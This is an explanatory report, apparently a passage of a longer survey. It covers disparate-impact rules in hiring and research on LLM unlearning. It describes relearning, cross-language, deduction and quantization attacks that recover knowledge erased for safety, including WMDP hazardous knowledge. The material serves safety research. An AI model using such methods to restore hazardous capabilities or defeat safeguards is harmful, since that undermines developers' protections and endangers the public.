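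Average premiums are weaker evidence of substitution. British men continued to pay more than women on average after the ban, but men also drive more miles and more expensive cars. To isolate the proxy, researchers have to hold the car, the driving record and the address constant and vary only the occupation. Even then, a changed price might reflect new claims data about that occupation.

### Judging employers by results

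*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) was an early US Supreme Court case about substitution. The company had openly kept Black workers out of its better-paid departments. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect in 1965, it began requiring aptitude tests, along with a high school diploma, for jobs in those departments. Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and neither measured the ability to do the work. The court held that the law also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

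Disparate-impact liability applies regardless of which proxy an employer uses or whether anyone intended to discriminate. If a practice excludes one group much more than another, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that a less harmful practice would work as well and that the employer refused to adopt it.

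Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 for how large a difference should attract attention. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Applied to Agan and Starr's figures, the rule gives mixed results:

| Practice | Black applicants selected | Others selected | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
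|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks before the ban | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.93 | No |
| Callbacks after the ban | 10.4% | 14.8% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Use of the box at realistic conviction rates | 12.1% | 13.1% | 0.92 | No |
| Rejection of everyone with a felony conviction, nobody else | 75% | 94% | 0.798 | Yes, just |

The first two rows compare Black and white applicants at the companies that removed the box. The third is calculated from the experiment's callback rates, 8.2% for people with convictions and 13.4% for those without, and the assumption that 25% of Black applicants and 6% of others have convictions. The four-fifths rule would therefore have caught the guessing that followed the ban, which a rule about application forms does not address, but missed ordinary use of the box, which the ban was designed to stop.

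Agencies judge employers one at a time, so a single hire can change the result when an employer has few applicants. If an employer receives 20 applications from each of two groups and hires five people from one and three from the other, the ratio of their hiring rates is 0.6. One more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.8, enough to pass. For an employer with 10,000 applicants, a ratio of 0.85 would pass even though it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Courts therefore often use tests of statistical significance as well.

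Critics also argue that the threat of liability pushes employers towards quotas. White candidates had done much better than Black candidates on a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, and the city, fearing a lawsuit, threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Employers can therefore break the law by discarding unequal results without such evidence, as well as by ignoring the disparity.

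The business-necessity defence can protect an accurate proxy, as Barocas and Selbst warned. The disparate-impact rule also depends on someone collecting data on race and bringing a case, and a rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied. Enforcement can also change with the government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, although workers can still sue employers themselves.

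## Unlearning experiments: recovering erased knowledge by retraining on related facts

A language model's weights may still contain the facts that unlearning was meant to erase, whereas an employer who can't see a criminal record has to guess at it. To test whether the facts remain, researchers retrain the model on some of them and check whether the others come back too.

### How unlearning changes a model

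In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. Gradient difference reverses this for the forget set but not for the retain set. It minimises

Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

The minus sign makes the algorithm raise the loss on the forget set, and the coefficient α sets how strongly it protects the retain set. When α is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent.

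The loss on a single word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns "1948" a probability of 90% as the year the World Health Organization was founded, its loss on that word is 0.11. Raising the loss to 4.6 cuts the probability to 1%. A change to the weights can do this either by deleting the date or by only stopping the model from producing it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, targets a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. On hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations in some layers towards a random vector, so the later layers receive little usable information. On harmless text, it keeps the activations close to their original values.

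### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

Deeb and Roger turned their thought experiment about the founding date into a formal definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This means the finished weights carry no information about Y. The condition is stricter than requiring wrong answers, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer still carries information about it. The condition applies only to answers that can't be worked out from general knowledge.

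Measuring this directly would mean training the same model in many alternative worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They chose facts so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (T) and tested it on the remaining fifth (V).

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. For the main results, they limited unlearning strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by impairing the model's performance on one format.

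Their measure of success was

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might raise its score too.

| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
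| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects that share little information | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP without skill questions and overlapping facts | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and birth years | Fine-tuning | Under 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

Retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

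A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much information survived, because guessing on a four-choice question gives 25%. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 62% after retraining, the recovery rate is 89%, but the unlearned model has kept 37 of the original's 45 points above chance, or 82%.

### Why the facts must have been hidden

The retraining material did not contain the answers to the test. To check that it did not reveal them indirectly, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never been trained on the random birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. If an unlearned model scores much higher than that after retraining, the answers must already have been in its weights. Unlearning had suppressed the retraining facts (T) and the test facts (V) in much the same way, so reversing the suppression for T also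 reversed it for V.

Deeb and Roger also tried the attack on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They trained it on birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers trained on them stayed intact. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

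A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that a method hid the facts. A low rate is weaker evidence that the method removed them, because if it hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might recover only T.

Unlearning looked more effective on the birthdays in the main experiment. A model that knew nearly all of them beforehand would have a recovery rate of about 25% from guessing alone, so a rate under 35% means that little was recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts, which they can be sure the model did not already know. Such tests may make a method look more robust than it would be on the hazardous knowledge that developers want to remove, though Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of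 invented facts.

### Slowing the return of knowledge

Models protected by later methods can still recover erased knowledge when retrained. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct protected by nine existing methods. The models initially scored 20–34% on WMDP's biology questions, and every one climbed back above 60% in at least some of the tests. One method designed to resist tampering kept its model near 31% under the gentlest retraining, but not under stronger retraining.

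Rosati and colleagues also devised a defence that makes ordinary training very slow without changing the model's outputs. They proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo the slowdown, both for this defence and for a broad class of similar methods. The resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size, so these methods can delay relearning but not prevent it.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They broke a model's activations down into principal components, the directions along which activations vary from one text to another. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Many facts share the dominant components,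 so retraining on one fact helps restore the others.

Under a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−c × σ² × t)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, t is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

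Xiao and colleagues therefore aimed the unlearning at the minor components and tested the result with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts. The table compares their results with those for LOCUS, a method from Das and Roy's *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) designed to confine unlearning to the parts of a model that matter most for a hazardous skill.

| Source | Model and questions | Method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After relearning |
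|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | Best combination with minor components | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Best combination with minor components | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
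| Das and Roy | Qwen3-8B, biology | Gradient ascent | 64.8% | 38.9% | 64.5% |
| Das and Roy | Qwen3-8B, biology | LOCUS | 64.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% |

The biology result of 26.4% comes closest to prevention of any in these experiments, since guessing would give 25%. The model also kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 64.5% on MMLU compared with 65.1% originally. Much of the combination's success came from two earlier techniques it includes. Targeting minor components without them barely helped, lowering RMU's score on the cybersecurity questions after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%.

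The combination may also have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. According to Xiao and colleagues, minor components hold information specific to individual examples, so unlearning that works through them might hide each fact separately, which is the case that Deeb and Roger warned their test could miss. The formula also implies that enough retraining would reverse the changes to minor components. Xiao and colleagues reply that the training signals along these components tend to cancel out across examples, so an attacker could not reliably reconstruct them.

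A quarter of the way through retraining, the LOCUS model had regained 25% of its lost accuracy in biology, and the gradient ascent model had regained 85%. By the end, they had regained 76% and 99%. Das and Roy describe recovery as "delayed rather than prevented". They did not choose retraining facts that were independent of the test, so some of the improvement could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

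Another approach, immunization, shapes a model before release so that harmful training progresses slowly. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) do this partly by creating a plateau, a region where small changes to the weights barely reduce the loss on harmful data. After a short relearning attack, an ordinary unlearned model answered 51% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while an immunized one answered only 26%. With more material to relearn from, the scores rose to 63% and 36%, which shows that the protection weakens as the attacker's resources grow.

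### Overlap with useful skills

Das and Roy's measurements help to explain why it is hard to remove a hazardous skill completely without harming useful ones. They paired hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and recorded how the model's activations differed. The main directions of difference form what they call the capability subspace, here the hazardous subspace. They built a useful subspace from the activations on ordinary harmless text, and measured the overlap as

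Ω = (1/r) × Σ cos²(θᵢ)

Here r is the number of directions in the hazardous subspace, and the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are at right angles, and 1 means the hazardous one lies entirely inside the useful one. For example, if a hazardous skill uses two directions, one at 45 degrees to the useful subspace and the other at 90 degrees, the overlap is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

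Das and Roy found overlaps of about 0.19–0.32 across three models and three hazardous fields. In Qwen3-8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions and the useful subspace has at most 64, two unrelated subspaces would overlap by less than 0.02 on average. The measurement may understate the true overlap with neighbouring skills, such as vaccine research, because subtracting a harmless question on the same topic cancels much of what the two have in common.

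LOCUS removes only the part of the hazardous subspace that lies outside the useful one. This protects useful skills. Qwen3-8B kept 95.8% of its general performance after LOCUS, compared with 87.4% after gradient ascent. But the shared part stays in the model, and retraining may rebuild the rest from it. Das and Roy did not test this explanation, which they could do by checking whether skills with more overlap return faster.

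The experiments did show that knowledge can return even when it is hard to detect. After LOCUS, a linear probe trained to read the answers to biology questions from the model's activations was right only about 31.5% of the time, down from more than 76%. Retraining still brought the model's own accuracy back to 58.4%.

Overlap can also help a developer who unlearns WMDP's questions and hopes the effect will spread to more dangerous knowledge. In Das and Roy's experiments, the effect did not spread far between fields. The hazardous subspaces for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity overlapped by only about 0.08–0.10, and unlearning biology lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about half a point in each of the other two fields. Such precision helps a developer keep other knowledge intact, but dangerous knowledge might also survive if it is too far from the test questions.

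In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) attributes the overlap partly to shared vocabulary and to early layers that process defensive and offensive work in similar ways. The method confines changes to directions that harmless questions in the same field hardly use. In Qwen3.5-4B, it cut compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% without reducing accuracy on matching harmless questions. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Ronchetti also reports that the method resisted a short relearning attack, but one version had lowered Gemma's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%, so there was very little lost accuracy for an attacker to recover.

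### Recovery in another language

A forget set states the facts to be erased in particular words, but the same facts can be stated in other words. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors in one language. They then made the models unlearn some of those facts, in the same language or a different one, by training them to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

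After Qwen2.5-7B learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English cut its score on English questions from 93 to about 3. Unlearning them in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish lowered that score by only 7–17 points. A developer who unlearns only in English can leave many answers intact if the model learned the facts in another language. When the model had learned them in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44.

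Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left the early layers, where different languages share a common representation, largely intact and mainly changed the later layers, which turn that representation into words. By shifting the activations in a single direction, without retraining, they recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B.

These models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's had learned the random birthdays, yet much of the knowledge came back. Facts learned this way are therefore not always easy to remove. The unlearning method may explain why the results differed from Deeb and Roger's. Training a model to say "I don't know" resembles refusal training, whereas gradient difference directly lowers the probability of the answer.

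### Who can retrain the model

Almost all of these experiments used open models with roughly 3–9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. A larger model might store each fact in more places, which would make removal harder, or it might separate hazardous skills from useful ones more cleanly, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

Most of the experiments also relied on multiple-choice questions, so a model that regains its score is not necessarily dangerous again. Deeb and Roger's test does not cover skills, because it is hard to divide a skill such as programming into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

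The value of a delay depends on who controls the weights. If a company keeps them private, outsiders can retrain the model only through a fine-tuning service, and the company decides how much training to allow. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who mixed harmful examples into a set of maths problems. After fine-tuning, an ordinary Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 23.9% of malicious prompts, compared with 3.7% for an immunized version. When the attacker had the weights and could train without limit, the immunized model's rate rose from 1% to 52.5%, close to the rates for two other defences. These figures measure how readily a model gives harmful answers, and that behaviour can return faster than lost knowledge.

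An attacker needs some hazardous material to retrain on, so relearning is most worrying when it also recovers facts the attacker did not have. Deeb and Roger's experiment shows that this can happen. If the tested facts are not independent of the retraining facts, a test cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from knowledge the model learned during retraining. Knowledge can also return by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks partly undid the unlearning.

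In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the main families of methods achieves true forgetting, which would make a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They consider suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Deeb and Roger are less strict, noting that a model could be safe if its hazardous knowledge were merely hard enough to reach. That may be adequate for a model behind a company's controls, but it is a poor basis for publishing weights, because the company cannot take them back if someone later finds an easier way to reach the knowledge.

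## Unlearning experiments: deducing an erased fact from facts the model keeps

An erased fact can sometimes be recovered without retraining the model. If it follows from other facts that the model still gets right, anyone can ask for those and deduce it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A developer makes a model forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, but the model still correctly names Arthur and Molly Weasley as the parents of both. Those answers imply that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so erasing only the sibling fact doesn't prevent anyone from learning it.

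### Superficial and deep unlearning

Unlearning is superficial if it removes only the target fact, and deep if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define this using a set of facts K and a set of rules R, such as "two people with the same father are siblings". The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K, whatever follows from them by the rules, whatever follows from those results, and so on until the rules give nothing new. If a method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

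k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In other words, the target must lie outside the closure of the remaining facts.

Blocking a deduction is harder when the model can apply rules repeatedly. Suppose the model knows who Ron's and Ginny's parents are, and that Arthur and Molly are married. A developer erases the facts that Ron and Ginny are siblings, that Arthur is Ron's father, and that Molly is Ginny's mother. The remaining facts don't list a shared parent, but Molly is still Ron's mother and Arthur's wife, and Arthur is still Ginny's father. If one rule makes a woman's husband the father of her children, the model can deduce that Arthur is Ron's father, and then that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The developer could have prevented this by also erasing the marriage, or by erasing both of Ron's links to his parents instead of one link for each child.

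Each of these solutions is a minimal deep unlearning set, which means that it blocks the deduction but would stop doing so if the developer put any of its facts back. Wu and colleagues' first measure, recall, is the share of a minimal set U* that the method removed. Where there are several such sets, they use the one with the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps:

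Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Suppose a model starts with the six Weasley facts and four unrelated ones, and a method erases the sibling fact, Ron's link to Arthur, and one unrelated fact. The method has removed two of the three facts in the nearest minimal set, so recall is 67%, and kept six of the seven facts outside it, so accuracy is 86%. The target can still be deduced from the facts about Molly. Any recall below 100% means the target is still deducible, because a method that blocked every deduction would have removed at least one whole minimal set.

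### One hundred fictitious relatives

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people from four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 kinship rules. They taught these facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to erase 55 of the family relations, one at a time.

The experiments compared gradient ascent with three other unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the target as a bad answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter also trains such a copy but uses it to adjust the probability of each next word.

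The table gives the average accuracy that remained once a method had reached a recall of at least 80%.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even the best combination lost 23% of the other facts to erase one. A recall of 80% is a lenient target, because a method can reach it and still leave the fact deducible. When Wu and colleagues instead required at least 80% accuracy, no method reached an average recall of 80%.

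Superficial unlearning, which aims to remove only the target fact, was much easier. Gradient ascent could do this without losing much else, whereas deep unlearning sometimes required removing more than ten facts. Deep unlearning mostly damaged related knowledge. After deep unlearning by gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations.

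### Clues that fall short of proof

Kinship rules are certain, but most real-world clues only suggest an answer. If a model no longer stores who runs a company, it may still store who oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, but together they make a good guess possible.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested for such clues by choosing 200 facts to unlearn from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A second model then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly these related facts supported the unlearned fact. On a sample of 50 unlearned facts, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

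The forgetting score was the proportional fall in this rating after unlearning. In most comparisons, it was at least 20% lower when the judge considered related facts than when it considered only the target. Standard tests, which check only the target, therefore overestimate forgetting. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, SCRUB, a method that trains a copy of the model to differ from the original only on the forget set, scored 0.609 on the target alone and 0.457 with related facts. Some of the larger percentage differences between the two scores mean less because the scores were close to zero.

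One erased fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model became unsure of this, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the erased fact from these two, although they do not prove who designed the building.

The gap between the two scores was small in some cases where unlearning had also damaged the surrounding knowledge. In another test of Qwen, SCRUB scored 0.963 on the target alone and 0.941 with related facts, but the model gave the same answers as before to only 61% of questions about nearby facts that had no bearing on the target.

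Unlearning looked more effective when Wei and colleagues counted only facts that the model affirmed with high confidence. An auditor who ignores the model's hesitant answers will therefore tend to overestimate how much it has forgotten.

### Cutting every path at the lowest cost

Wang and colleagues designed a three-step method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), to choose which supporting facts to erase.

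DUMIC first searches for paths from Ron to Ginny. It prompts the model for people and things related to Ron, then for those related to each answer, and records every path that reaches Ginny. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that decodes words from a model's intermediate layers, to find people missing from the answers. On Gemma4-31B, adding the lens raised the number of usable paths from 828 to 1,376 across 100 targets.

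Next, a language model checks whether the facts on each path imply the target. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny attend the same school does not imply that they are siblings. DUMIC also drops any path containing a fact in which the original model's confidence is too low.

DUMIC treats the remaining facts as a graph and weights each fact by the model's confidence in it. It then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. An ordinary unlearning method then erases these facts along with the target.

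A hypothetical diagram has Ron on the left, Ginny on the right, and their parents in between, with Arthur above Molly. Lines join each child to each parent and Arthur to Molly. The model's assumed confidence is 0.6 for Ron–Arthur, 0.9 for Ron–Molly, 0.9 for Arthur–Ginny, 0.7 for Molly–Ginny and 0.95 for Arthur–Molly.

| Supporting facts erased | Cost | Path still open |
|---|---|---|
| Ron–Arthur and Molly–Ginny | 1.3 | Ron–Molly–Arthur–Ginny |
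| Ron–Arthur and Ron–Molly | 1.5 | None |
| Arthur–Ginny and Molly–Ginny | 1.6 | None |
| All five | 4.05 | None |

The first option erases the weakest link on each of the two short paths, but a longer path through the marriage remains open. The second option is the minimum cut. It keeps three of the five supporting facts but also erases who Ron's parents are, which nobody had asked to remove.

The model's confidence in a fact is a convenient but crude measure of how much is lost by erasing it. DUMIC tends to erase facts the model holds weakly, even though these may matter more to users than facts it holds firmly.

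### What the cuts cost

Wang and colleagues built a reference graph of 4,122 relations from the seven novels and chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets. The table shows their results for Gemma4-31B with NPO-GDR, which combines NPO with ordinary training on a retain set.

| Facts in the forget set | Number of facts | Forgetting | Local knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
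| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Targets and minimum cuts | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |

The forgetting score measures damage to the supporting paths, not whether the model can still recall the target directly. A path's confidence equals the model's confidence in the path's least certain fact. If the model's confidence in the two facts on a path falls from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.3, the path's confidence halves from 0.6 to 0.3, so the path scores 0.5. If the model gets either fact wrong, the path scores 1. Wang and colleagues average these scores over each target's paths, then over all the targets.

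Because the score is an average, a target with ten paths could score 0.9 if unlearning had broken nine of them, even though the one left open is enough to deduce the erased fact. A score of 0.583 is a clear improvement on 0.387 but falls well short of blocking every path.

Local knowledge is the share of answers that stayed the same on a sample of nearby facts. The sample leaves out the target's supporting facts, so local knowledge does not count the most direct loss. The developer deliberately erases 132 facts that nobody objected to when using minimum cuts, and 539 when erasing all the supporting facts.

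Erasing every supporting fact from Gemma by gradient ascent or plain NPO gave a perfect forgetting score of 1, but local knowledge and reasoning both fell to zero, leaving the model unable to deduce anything. The trade-off was less severe with SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, which scored 0.809 for forgetting and kept 0.790 of local knowledge when used to erase all supporting facts.

Minimum cuts also worked better on Qwen3.5-27B. With NPO-GDR, they scored 0.883 for forgetting and kept 0.891 of local knowledge, compared with 0.947 and 0.613 when the developer erased every supporting fact. The models probably differ partly because the search missed more paths on Gemma. It found 1,376 usable paths there, compared with 2,794 in the reference graph. On Qwen, it found 2,618, compared with 3,197. DUMIC can cut only the paths it finds, but the forgetting score covers every path in the reference graph.

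To test whether minimum cuts succeeded only because they added training examples, Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the minimum-cut set. With all five unlearning methods, the minimum cuts still produced more forgetting, by 0.033 to 0.167, but preserved less local knowledge.

Forgetting became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. SimNPO's score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less thoroughly. Removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge would probably involve far more than 200 targets.

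### Weaker pressure on neighbouring facts

A developer does not have to erase every supporting fact completely. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) applies full unlearning pressure to the examples listed for removal and weaker pressure to related ones. In one scenario from the paper, a company wants a model to forget that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, but another document gives the same figure for Acme's largest investment of the year.

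On GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, this approach reduced leakage by up to 49.5 percentage points compared with erasing the listed examples alone. It also preserved more of the answers the model was supposed to keep, so a wider deletion does not always lose more of them than a narrow one. But much of the erased information still leaked. In one test that aimed to delete complete answers about fictitious authors, about 47% of attempts to recover them succeeded.

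*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its method suppresses the target while training the model to preserve closely related facts. On Llama-3-8B, the method achieved a perfect forgetting score on questions that required several steps of reasoning, and the model's score on the retained facts fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. However, the researchers chose retained facts that offered no path to the target, so this second score does not measure any loss of supporting facts. They also asked the model to make the deduction itself, and a model that fails at that may still supply the supporting facts one by one to a user who can do the reasoning.

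### Six ways to ask

Results also depend on the form of the deduction. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on three models with six forms of multi-step question. A chain question might ask which continent contains a person's country of citizenship, without naming the country. An elimination question rules out all but one of the possible answers. A modus tollens question uses the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false.

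On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method reduced accuracy by 63.5% on chain questions, but by only 34.9% on elimination questions and 27.6% on modus tollens. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 88.6% on modus tollens but 33.3% on elimination. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words made the model more accurate on modus tollens than it was before unlearning. A developer who tests only direct questions and chains, as most earlier benchmarks do, could therefore miss the type of question that most often recovers the erased fact.

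Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the erased answers without supplying any new information. In one attack, they stored the model's weights at lower precision, which people often do to save memory. When gradient ascent had been used to erase the answers from Llama, this restored 85.7% of the erased answers to direct questions and 88.5% of those to multi-step questions.

### From family facts to hazardous skills

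To keep a model from reaching a forbidden conclusion, a developer has to block every way of deducing it, and each block removes something the model was allowed to know. The evidence comes from facts about people, companies and stories, so extending it to hazardous skills is an inference.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue, without an experiment of their own, that a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They also warn that removing detailed knowledge of security flaws could leave the model unable to recognise and avoid similar flaws.

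*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from a hazardous field. It uses Wikipedia to generate about 353,000 questions on subjects at increasing distances from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B lowered accuracy most on subjects near those topics. Yet accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on other questions about closely related subjects. The methods therefore harmed permitted knowledge and still left much of the nearby material intact. The questions test separate facts, so the results do not show whether anyone could combine the surviving ones into a hazardous skill.

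The experiments with family facts could understate or overstate the risk from dangerous knowledge. Wu and colleagues had a complete list of facts and rules, but nobody has such a list for making a toxin or breaking into a computer, so a developer could not confirm that every way of deducing an erased fact was gone. But practical skills often require judgement and experience that can't be deduced from facts, so a model that could deduce each fact might still be of limited help.

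How much other knowledge a model loses in unlearning may also depend on how it stores what it knows. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that stored the unwanted knowledge more separately lost less of everything else. Developers might therefore reduce accidental damage by training models differently, but they would still have to remove facts that imply the target. For example, the names of Ron's and Ginny's parents imply that the two are siblings, so at least some of those names would have to be removed however separately the model stores them.

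*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that even a complete cut blocks only deductions from what the model knows, and a user may know more. After the minimum cut in the Weasley graph, the model no longer knows who Ron's parents are, but it still knows that Arthur is Ginny's father. A user who knows that Arthur is Ron's father can ask who Arthur's children are.

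## Pretraining experiments: models that never saw the banned material

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the banned material, and retraining often shows that much of it is still in the weights afterward. Data filtering removes the material before training, so retraining has nothing to uncover and an attacker must teach the model the material.

If a developer deletes every trace of the World Health Organization's founding date from the training data, the weights will carry no information about it, which is Deeb and Roger's standard for full removal. But a news report about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 also reveals the date, and a filter that searches for mentions of the founding would probably miss it. Filtering mistakes are also hard to correct, because a developer who discovers after training that the filter missed a topic has to retrain the model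 or fall back on unlearning.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web text, and the last 50 billion, used in a final training phase, included more instructional and specialist material. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions.

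To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data.

The strong filter removed every suspect document without using the classifier, which eliminated 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the final one. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

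O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Always picking the longest answer gets 46%, so the model's score shows less knowledge than it seems to. Some of the recovery in relearning experiments that used these questions may therefore have been better guessing.

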